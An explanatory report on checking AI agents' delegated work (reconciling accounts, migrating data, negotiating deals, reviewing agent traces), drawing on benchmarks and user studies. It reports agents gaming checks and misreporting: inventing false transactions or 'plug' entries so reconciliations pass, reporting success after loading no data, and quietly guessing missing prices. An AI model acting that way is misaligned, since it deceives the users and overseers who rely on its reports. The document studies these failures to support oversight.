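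A more serious problem is that a source can support a false claim. If the trade association miscounted its members' sales, the claim about lamps can match the survey and still be wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues criticise citation checks because a source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They found an example in SciFact, a set of scientific claims for testing fact-checkers. It labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, because a Swedish study found no convincing link between the disease and common variants of the gene. But geneticists regard CHEK2 as a breast cancer gene because some rarer variants raise the risk. A strict judge might object that the study covered only common variants, but checking the lamp claim against the trade survey alone could not reveal the association's miscount.

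Contradiction transparency partly solves this problem. If the agent also found official statistics showing that lamp sales fell, it would lose marks for hiding the conflict, and the manager would know to look into it. However, the measure counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved. An agent that stopped at the survey would have no conflict to report, so it would lose no marks. The map would at least show that the agent had only one survey, which would give the manager a reason to look for the official figures.

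## Reconciled accounts

A set of accounts, unlike a research report, contains a figure that has to come out right if the work is sound. Reconciliation means matching two records of the same money and accounting for every difference between them. A firm keeps a ledger of what it has received and paid, and the bank keeps its own record of the same account. At the end of the month, the two should show the same balance once someone has explained the items that appear in only one of them.

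Some differences between the ledger and the bank statement are harmless. If the firm sends a supplier a cheque on the 30th, the ledger shows the payment at once, but the statement shows it only after the supplier pays the cheque in. The bank may also have charged a fee that nobody has entered in the ledger yet. Other differences come from mistakes, and the purpose of reconciliation is to tell these from the harmless ones.

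The manager in the first section received a spreadsheet whose two totals matched to the cent. Something could still be missing or wrong, much as a program can pass its tests and be faulty. If the totals had still disagreed, the manager could have been certain there was a problem.

### A difference of $340

Suppose the ledger shows $24,840 in the bank account and the bank shows $24,500. Two mistakes explain the difference. The firm paid a supplier's $900 invoice twice, but the ledger contains only one of the payments. A customer also paid a $560 invoice, and nobody recorded the payment. The first mistake makes the ledger $900 too high and the second makes it $560 too low, so overall it is $340 too high.

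An agent that finds neither mistake can still make the totals agree by entering a $340 expense and calling it "bank charges".

| | After the agent's entry | After the right entries |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in the ledger | $24,500 | $24,500 |
| Money the supplier should return | $0 | $900 |
| Money the customer appears to owe | $560 | $0 |
| Expense that never happened | $340 | $0 |

The cash is right in both columns. Bookkeepers record every transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. The agent's entry has both, so the books still balance.

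The firm doesn't know that it can reclaim $900, and it will probably send a reminder to a customer who has already paid. If it eventually writes off the $560 as a bad debt, its books will show $900 of false expenses ($340 + $560), the same amount the supplier is holding. Next month's reconciliation is unlikely to reveal the error, because it starts from two balances that agree.

Accountants call an unsupported entry of this kind a plug. They tolerate plugs for trivial amounts, when finding the cause would cost more than it is worth. But in 2010, one office of the US Defense Department's accounting service made $1.03 billion of unsupported adjustments to get balances to agree. The $340 difference might look trivial to a small firm, but it is what remains after two larger errors partly cancel. If the customer's invoice had also been for $900, the totals would have agreed without a plug, leaving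 no difference to investigate.

### Checks that would find the $900

The costs below are rough guesses for a firm with 200 lines on its monthly bank statement.

| Check | What it would expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the spreadsheet's bank total with the bank's own website | Nothing in this case, but it would catch a bank balance that the agent got wrong | A minute |
| Ask for the document behind each adjustment the agent made | The $340 expense, which has none | A few minutes |
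| Search the statement for equal payments to the same supplier | The second $900 payment | A few minutes, plus time to rule out genuine repeats such as rent |
| Match every bank line to one ledger entry | Both mistakes | About 100 minutes at 30 seconds a line, or less if a program pairs the obvious ones |
| Ask the supplier for a statement of account | The $900 overpayment | An email and a few days' wait |
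| Ask customers with overdue invoices whether they have paid | The $560 payment | An email each, and perhaps some goodwill |

Asking for the documents that support each adjustment is the most efficient check, since a reconciliation usually needs few adjustments. It would show the manager that the work is unfinished, though not what went wrong. It would miss a plug, an amount invented to make the accounts agree, if the agent had hidden it by changing a real entry, for example by raising a $1,100 repair bill to $1,440. Matching every line would catch that too, but it is most of the job the manager delegated. The supplier's statement is valuable because it comes from outside the firm, and an independent auditor might ask for one for the same reason.

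### How agents get totals to agree

Agents have invented entries to pass reconciliation checks. In 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, used a benchmark called AccountingBench to test how well models could keep a real software company's books over a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before interpreting the source data correctly, struggled to fix them, and then stopped trying to. Each month starts with the previous month's closing balances, so the errors accumulated.

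The models still consistently passed their reconciliation checks. A thread on the discussion site frontpage quotes Penrose's explanation that models could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", which their instructions explicitly forbade. Those models are now well out of date, so the size of their errors is weak evidence of how current agents perform, but the test clearly shows that a monthly check can keep passing while the books get worse.

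Totals can also agree because both records leave out the same thing. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciled two records of the costs a fictional law firm had advanced to its clients. Both showed $0.00. The agent reported that they agreed, suggested relabelling three transactions worth $2,950, and said that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. But the firm had wrongly booked $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as its own expense instead of an advance, so the fees were missing from both records. The agent had retrieved the bills but never opened the document that determined how to record them.

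Sometimes accounts can't be reconciled because the documents contradict each other, and the right answer is to say so. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would do this. Six models received bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other papers from fictional businesses. They had to write the accounting entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a final balance sheet. The documents were consistent in 480 bundles. The other 230 contained a planted contradiction, such as an expired exemption certificate behind an invoice that charged no tax. For these, a model was supposed to report the problem and leave the balance sheet empty.

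The models flagged a contradiction in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80%) and correctly identified it in 994 (72%). In the 270 attempts where they flagged nothing, a user would presumably have received a normal-looking balance sheet based on documents that could not all be right. The models did best when arithmetic revealed the contradiction. They correctly identified it in 98% of cases where a bank statement's closing balance didn't match its transactions, but in only 23% of cases where a business reclaimed tax without the documents to support it.

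Telling a model that its totals disagree can make it worse at identifying contradictions in the documents. In a smaller test, Tumpati and colleagues compared each model's balance sheet with the model's own entries, told it about any differences, and let it revise its answer once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested. But the share of contradictions that Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly named fell by 52 points. The other two models lost 17 and 13 points, and the 13-point drop could be chance. The test included only 23 contradictions, so Haiku's drop amounts to 12 of them. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed models to reconcile the figures when they should have questioned the documents. A manager who sends accounts back with the message "these don't match, please fix" may have the same effect.

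### Balance sheets that don't follow from their entries

The same study found a simpler fault. A balance sheet should be just the sum of the opening balances and the period's entries. Tumpati and colleagues therefore scored each of the 480 consistent bundles twice, once using the balance sheet the model stated and once using the one they calculated from the model's entries.

| Model | Stated balance sheet was right | Balance sheet implied by the entries was right | Entries submitted, as a share of the number expected |
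|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

The gap was 26 to 41 points for four of the six models. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet nearly half the time, but the balance sheet it stated was almost always wrong. Grok's small gap is less impressive because the model left out most of the entries.

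Users can easily avoid this fault by letting a spreadsheet or accounting program do the adding. They should be more careful with balances that an agent types into a summary or an email. Users also can't tell from the addition whether an entry is based on the right evidence. In the smaller set of bundles, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it had the right accounts and amount. Stronger citation instructions lowered this rate by only 1.4 points, whereas removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26. Anyone who checks such an entry will open the wrong invoice and have to search for the right one.

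The models in this test are older or cheaper than today's best, and GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort. The documents were cleaner than real paperwork, with no handwriting or missing pages, which would tend to make the task easier.

### Mostly right and completely right

APEX-Accounting tested stronger models in July 2026. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks, 61 of them reconciliations, and an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria per task. Nine models attempted every task eight times. The table shows the three models with the highest average scores.

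| Model | Criteria met, on average | Tasks completely right in a single attempt | Tasks completely right at least once in eight attempts | Tasks completely right in all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |

The best model met more than half of the criteria, but no model could be relied on to complete more than about four of the 160 tasks. On 93 of the tasks, no model ever got everything right. Running an agent several times raises the chance that one attempt is right, but this helps only if the user can tell which attempt that is.

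Some of the unmet criteria behind the 56% average were probably minor, and that average would be acceptable if they all were. But in accounts, the missing part can be the reason for doing the work. The agent that overlooked the $23,500 met 11 of its task's 24 criteria, partly by confirming that the totals agreed. Most of the best models' failures that Benchek and colleagues classified were reasoning errors, often made after the model had found the right documents. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a discrepancy and then omits or contradicts it in the final entry.

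These scores are too low to represent ordinary bookkeeping. Mercor, the company that built the benchmark, started with 599 candidate tasks and kept those for the fictional companies on which three strong models did worst. It also excluded tasks in which the correct response was to ask a question. The standard seems fair, since independent experts who redid 20 of the tasks disagreed with the official answers on only 3 of 276 criteria.

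Newer models are much better at this kind of work. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on office tasks from simulated organisations, including 67 finance tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol met every required criterion on 34.3% of the finance tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 88.1%. These tasks were evidently easier than those in APEX-Accounting, where GPT-5.6 Sol managed 8.4%. Across all fields, GPT-6 Astra still missed at least one critical requirement in 20.8% of tasks, a failure that *OfficeTown* defines as making the work essentially invalid or unusable.

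### The price of a missed error

A score that counts criteria gives a missed $40 the same weight as a missed $40,000. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, measured mistakes by the amount of money involved. They generated a year of books and tax filings for fictional Brazilian companies, planted errors in the records, and had agents and ordinary programs look for them. Because the agents audited existing accounts, the study concerns how well agents can check books, not how well they keep them.

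The loss for each company was

loss = expected cost of the errors missed + R$250 × number of false alarms

where R$250 is the assumed cost of the professional time spent on a false alarm. For some kinds of error, the expected cost is the amount plus a 75% fine, multiplied by an assumed 15% chance that the tax authority acts. Missing an error of R$40,000 would then cost 0.15 × 1.75 × 40,000 = R$10,500, as much as 42 false alarms.

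| Approach, with clearly legible documents | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| Report every type of error without looking | R$43,836 |
| File the books as they are | R$39,086 |
| Basic fixed rules | R$15,719 |
| Best agent, together with the basic rules | R$5,699 |
| Fuller fixed rules | R$108 |

The agent prevented most of the loss, but a conventional program prevented nearly all of it. On badly scanned documents, the program's loss rose to R$4,937, compared with R$5,986 for the agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The program had an advantage it would not have in a real firm, because the researchers added its extra rules after seeing the first results, and the planted errors used regular wording. But the agent also struggled when the researchers changed the wording, finding only 20 of 45 errors of three reworded kinds.

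In a later set of 60 companies, adding an agent to the fuller rules exposed 9 more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. The average loss fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance, because a few of the errors exposed were expensive. The result was worse for 45 of the 54 companies where the agent changed anything. By the study's estimate, the agent is worth adding only if a false alarm costs less than about R$581 to investigate.

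Theodoro and Theodoro call all these findings exploratory and have withdrawn some claims from earlier drafts. Their best agent used a relatively small model, so the study doesn't show that fixed rules beat the strongest agents. It suggests that a firm should run cheap fixed checks first and judge an agent by what it adds to them.

### Cleaned and migrated data

People who clean data or move it to a new system rely on similar totals. Suppose an agent moves 12,000 customer records to a new database, losing three customers and copying three others twice. The new database also has 12,000 records, so comparing the counts doesn't reveal the errors. Comparing column sums can also miss errors. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns of database queries that run cleanly but group figures by the wrong key. If an agent groups sales by the customer's billing country when the user wanted the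 delivery country, every country's figure may be wrong even though the grand total is right.

Even a check that every value survived can miss other problems. Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues (*Schemas That Hold*, 2026) had a general-purpose coding agent load five public biomedical datasets into databases, five times each. Every run that loaded data preserved every value, but only 17 of the 25 runs set up the database to reject duplicate measurements and measurements that belonged to no known sample. In a test with a planted error, the agent stored two conflicting labels for one sample as if both were valid. One run reported success after loading nothing, which a simple count would have caught.

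Data cleaning is harder to check because the values are supposed to change. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) could not score its agents on the original datasets because no trusted clean version existed. Where scoring was possible, the best set-up with a language model scored 0.421 on a scale from 0 to 1, where both missed errors and false alarms lower the score. Ordinary automated checks without a language model scored 0.561.

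Rankothge and colleagues built their own system so that language models propose how to organise the data but never write a value. Ordinary code loads each row or sets it aside with a reason, and cancels a batch unless

rows prepared = rows loaded + rows set aside

The system loaded 6,274,723 of one dataset's 6,274,741 measurements and set aside the other 18. This is still a check on totals, but no model can make it pass by inventing a row, and a person can look through the 18 exceptions in minutes. An agent that reconciles accounts could likewise list the $340 as an unexplained difference. The spreadsheet would be less tidy, but the manager would have a reason to look for the $900.

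## Negotiated deals and other results with no visible comparison

The manager in the first section can read every term of the $15,600 software licence but can't check whether a lower price was possible, because the vendor has no reason to reveal the lowest price it would have accepted. By contrast, a firm that has paid a supplier's invoice twice can ask the supplier for a statement and find the extra $900.

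### A licence for $94,000

A reservation price is the most that a buyer would pay, or the least that a seller would accept, before preferring no deal at all. The bargaining surplus is the gap between the two reservation prices, and haggling over the price decides how the two sides divide it. If B is the buyer's reservation price, S is the seller's and P is the price they agree on, then

buyer's share of the surplus = (B − P) / (B − S)

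Companies already have agents negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Suppose a company would pay up to $100,000 for a licence, and its agent buys it for $94,000.

| | The vendor would have accepted $80,000 | The vendor would have accepted $93,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $94,000 | $94,000 |
| Bargaining surplus | $20,000 | $7,000 |
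| Surplus won by the buyer | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Buyer's share | 30% | 86% |

The agent bargained poorly if the vendor would have taken $80,000, and very well if the vendor would have gone no lower than $93,000. The firm receives the same contract either way, so paying a lawyer to reread it would not help the firm find out which is true.

The agent may report that it talked the vendor down from $110,000, but this is weak evidence of a good deal because the vendor chose the opening figure and may have padded it. A reseller's quote is better evidence. If the reseller offers the same licence for $88,000, the firm knows it could have paid less. But if the reseller wants $97,000, the vendor might still have accepted $80,000, so outside quotes can expose a bad deal more easily than confirm a good one. Even the vendor may not know its exact limit, since a salesperson one sale short of a quarterly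 target might agree to a price in the last week of March that they would refuse in April.

Researchers can get around the problem by setting both reservation prices themselves, or by having agents sell the same goods several times.

### The same bicycle at two prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then made deals without consulting anyone.

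Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants did not learn which market counted, or how the four differed, until they had answered a survey.

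The copies allowed a comparison that an ordinary seller never gets to make. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, Opus earned an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid an estimated $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. These estimates may overstate the difference in bargaining skill if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

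The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split, and these people had seen the results side by side, which a real customer would not.

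However, 28 people are too few to show that users can't tell the difference. If 70% of people preferred the Opus results, a test of this size would fail to detect that preference about half the time. Those who preferred Haiku's results may also have been right, since Haiku may have bought something they liked more. Users could also notice some failures without comparing results. One employee came to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought the exact snowboard he already owned.

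A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well agents knew what people wanted. Employees in six offices each gave away a book after a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading. They also ranked ten books themselves so that the researchers could score the agents against their rankings. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as the employees they represented, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people, and that they traded well with the information they had. A participant who goes home with a decent novel has no way to know that somebody else received a book they would have liked more.

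### Agents that bargain with other agents

Simulations allow many more negotiations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost, and it was not supposed to sell for less than that.

When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, a buyer that also used DeepSeek-R1 got an average of 6.1% off the retail price, while one that used GPT-3.5 got 3.0%. Either discount would look like a successful negotiation to a user who saw only one. Weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than the strong one, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. These figures cover 39 cases with an average price of about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect the price of houses.

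Buyer agents with generous budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. A user could catch this in seconds by looking up the retail price, but that check would not show that an agent had settled for a 3% discount when it could have got 6%.

An agent can also lose money by failing to wait for a better offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. They scored each purchase as

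customer's gain = value × fit − price

where fit was 1 if the order included everything the customer had asked for and 0 if anything was missing. A customer who wanted live music with dinner would notice its absence. The price is different. If an agent accepts the first offer, at $14, the customer never sees the $11 offer that would have arrived a minute later.

The agents took the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. But when the researchers gave the agents the three best matches to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain.

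Neither simulation included real customers, so neither can show whether people would notice. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested, but they still differ. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared 13 newer models on surplus efficiency, roughly the share of the available surplus that an agent wins. Among models that reached agreement at least 97% of the time, surplus efficiency ranged from 0.52 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubao closed the most deals of the 13 models, reaching agreement 99.9% of the time, so a user who counted signed contracts would have ranked it first. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that of nine models tested as shopping agents, only Claude Opus never bought an obviously fake deal.

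Reading the messages in a negotiation may not tell a user whether the deal is good. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not reliably use it to get better terms, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. When the researchers made agents state what they wanted in return for each concession, individual messages looked more strategic but the deals were no more efficient. A user who read those messages might well be impressed by a mediocre deal.

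Model size is also an unreliable guide. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, larger Qwen models bargained better than smaller ones. But *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model trained to negotiate that won more than twice the surplus of much larger general-purpose models, including a version of GPT-5.4.

It is also unclear what users should tell their agents. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay significantly less, and they did not earn significantly more once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Yet *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that in 9,840 simulated supply negotiations, the level of patience in an agent's instructions influenced who got the surplus more than any other factor. The findings may be compatible, since an agent can haggle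 rudely and still give in early. The best level of patience also depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a user would have to find it by experiment.

The company that makes the agent may also limit how hard it bargains. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. There are good reasons for such restraint, but a user could not tell from a contract how much they had lost because of it.

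### Comparing two agents over hundreds of deals

One contract can't show which of two agents negotiates better, but a large number of contracts can. Suppose prices for comparable licences vary by 10% (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the agent, and one agent pays 2% less than the other on average. The number of deals needed from each agent is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10% / 2%)² ≈ 390

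The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2%.

A firm that bought five such licences a month through each agent would need six and a half years to make enough deals for a reliable comparison, and would probably have replaced both agents by then. Comparing a few deals by eye is very unreliable, because if prices follow a bell curve, the better agent gets the lower price in only about 56% of pairs. If the real difference were 1%, the firm would need four times as many deals.

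A 2% difference may still matter. On the $94,000 licence it comes to $1,880, which is 9% of the surplus if the vendor's lowest acceptable price was $80,000 and 27% if it was $93,000.

The comparison needs far fewer deals when prices vary less. If they varied by 5% instead of 10%, about 98 deals per agent would be enough. Having agents trade identical goods, as Anthropic did, helps a lot by reducing this variation. Simulated deals are also easy to produce in bulk. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a comparison of five models. If the researchers divided the negotiations evenly among the 25 possible pairings of buyer and seller, each pairing had 600.

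A provider whose agents buy thousands of licences may have enough real deals to compare two versions of its agent by assigning them to customers at random and comparing the prices the customers pay. It would also have to count the deals that fell through, because an agent that walks away from every expensive vendor will have a low average price but leave some customers without software. Zhu and colleagues handled this problem by comparing payments only in cases that every pairing had completed.

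Such a test would show which version pays less on average, but both might pay far more than the best price available. It also wouldn't show whether a particular customer's contract was a good one. Customers would benefit from the comparison only if the provider published or acted on it. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) makes a similar point about platforms, where the effect on later consumers depends partly on what the platform observes and shares.

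### Insurance, job applicants and forecasts

Users also don't see the alternatives in other delegated choices, but they can sometimes find them later. Suppose an agent chooses a home insurance policy for $1,200 a year. If it saved the quotes it rejected, the user can compare their prices and written exclusions. If it didn't, the user can request new quotes, although prices may have changed. It is harder to find out how another insurer would have handled a claim. Most customers make no claim in a given year, and someone whose insurer takes five months to pay for a burst pipe still doesn't know whether a rival would have paid within one month. Complaint statistics can show how insurers treat customers on average.

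When an agent screens job applicants, the employer sees how the people it hired perform but not how the others would have performed. Suppose the agent picks 20 of 200 applicants for interview, and nine of the 180 it rejected are as good as the person who gets the job. If the employer interviewed ten of the rejected applicants at random, it would have only about a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the nine. Doing this for every vacancy would gradually show how often the agent overlooks good people. The extra interviews have to take place while the applicants are still available, and an interview is only a rough guide to how someone would do the job.

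Forecasts are the easiest of the three to compare later, because the same event tests every forecast of it. If an agent gives a product a 70% chance of selling 5,000 units by March, the firm can write down its own estimate on the same day and score both in April. The squared error, a common score, is 0.09 for a forecast of 70% and 0.01 for one of 90% if the event happens. One event is weak evidence of who forecasts better, since a reckless forecaster can be lucky, but the evidence gets stronger with more events. The comparisons become unreliable when the forecast changes what people do. If the agent predicts poor sales and the firm responds by doubling its advertising, nobody will find out what sales would have been without the warning.

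In some expert work, no later event shows which answer was right, because the evidence supports more than one. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in cause-and-effect analysis use an AI agent to study data and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists, who did not know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The researchers could measure this influence because they had randomly given other specialists an agent that favoured the opposite option. Someone working with a single agent could not make that comparison.

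### Whether an acceptable deal is enough

A reasonable objection is that most buyers want the software, not the largest possible share of the surplus. The firm was willing to pay $100,000 and paid $94,000, so it is better off than with no deal. If its staff would have spent $3,000 worth of time negotiating the contract, the firm saves money even if its agent overpaid by $1,880. The employees in Project Deal seem to have felt much the same. They were broadly satisfied with their agents, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

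The firm can also easily verify that a price is acceptable by comparing it with its own limit. In the simulations by Liang and Xu, the least capable models accepted, in 19.2% of negotiations, contracts that left their side worse off than no deal. The rate for the stronger models was at most 0.6%. A simple program could block such contracts before anyone signs them.

But a buyer's limit should depend on the alternatives, and the buyer may not know them all. If another company sells equally good software for $85,000, the firm has no reason to pay $94,000 for this licence, whatever limit it gave the agent. Small losses also add up for frequent buyers. A company that spends $5 million a year through its agent loses $100,000 by paying 2% too much, even if every contract it signs is acceptable.

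Telling an agent what price is acceptable may even raise the price. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' average discounts varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets. Part of this gap is probably automatic, because a buyer with a small budget can afford only heavily discounted deals. But agents with budgets at or above the retail price also tended to accept the first offer they could afford, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. The firm could tell its agent to spend no more than $90,000 and to ask before going higher. If the vendor's limit really is $93,000, the firm can still buy the licence after one extra message.

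## What users notice when they review an agent's result

A buyer can't tell from a signed contract that the vendor would have accepted a lower price. Many other errors, such as a wrong date or a price the agent made up, are visible to anyone who looks in the right place. Researchers have measured how often people spot such errors by giving them agents' work to review and counting what they missed.

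Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three of these studies at Microsoft Research, with twelve people in each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a trace of its steps as text and screenshots.

### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save over four aquarium visits by buying annual passes. Participants could correct the agent and try again, so the table shows what each person and the agent achieved together. It leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

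| Task | What a full check involves | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in the cart | Looking at the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser | Searching the site for missing recipes | 5 of 10 |
| Compare aquarium prices | Finding every price and its conditions, then redoing the sum | 10 of 12 |

Wrong results were more common on tasks that were harder to check. But these tasks were also harder for the agent, so the figures don't isolate the effect of checking.

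The one failure with the pizza was easy to spot. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and believed the trace when it listed three items as added, although the cart contained only two.

The most common cause of wrong aquarium results was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated one. This happened to six participants. Three noticed, but none of those three ended up with the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents could get different prices. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

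Some participants noticed a problem but accepted the result. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust the result anyway. The wrong results therefore include errors that people noticed but did not fix. Leaving an error unfixed may be reasonable when little is at stake.

### Three ways to display the same work

The second study tested only whether people could recognise a wrong answer. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, received finished answers to questions such as which gyms near a New York park offer classes before 7 a.m. Each answer came with one of three summaries of the agent's work, and participants could also open the full trace. The summary was either a flowchart that showed the agent's actions as connected boxes, a citation display that gave a short written justification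 linked to screenshots, or a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

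The ranking is tentative because each display had its own questions, and the errors may have been easier to spot in some than in others. Participants could also answer that they did not have enough information to judge. The researchers accepted this response for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

In two of the six wrong answers, the agent said that nothing matched the request when something did. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other displays made the agent seem more confident than was justified.

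### More confidence and the same number of missed errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace, so that users could click on a requirement to see the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer gave the saving from annual passes to a Philadelphia museum as $195 instead of $265. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer.

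| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they detected an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper does not report how many wrong answers people detected, but its averages are possible only if they detected 13 with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because people rejected no right answers with it, while they rejected two with the ordinary trace.

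With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, and this doubt could have prompted a second look. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this. A requirement got a tick if the agent reported meeting it, even if the agent was wrong.

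Twelve participants are enough to show that competent users miss errors even when they are looking for them, but too few to estimate how often users in general do so or to rule out a useful improvement from the new display. Even if the display truly raised the detection rate from 54% to 75%, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing it. The time saving could be due to chance, and the true increase in misplaced confidence could be anywhere from almost zero to very large. Several participants said they wouldn't check so carefully in everyday life, so detection rates outside the laboratory may be lower.

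### When the process looks reasonable

In the second study, six of the twelve participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical", and another wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A good plan doesn't guarantee a right answer, because an agent can carry it out badly. Looking up each aquarium price, multiplying by four visits and comparing the total with the price of the passes is the right method, but it can give the wrong answer if the agent guesses one of the prices. A sensible plan is still some evidence that the answer is right. Suppose 70 of an agent's 100 answers are right, and the process looks reasonable for all 70 of them and for 25 of the 30 wrong ones. A user who sees a reasonable process should then raise their estimate that the answer is right from 70% to only about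 74%.

Participants in the third study often checked the parts where mistakes would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. This may be why the flowchart, which emphasised the overall plan, did worst in the second study.

Sometimes, however, users can tell that something is wrong only by looking at the process. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own routine tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all.

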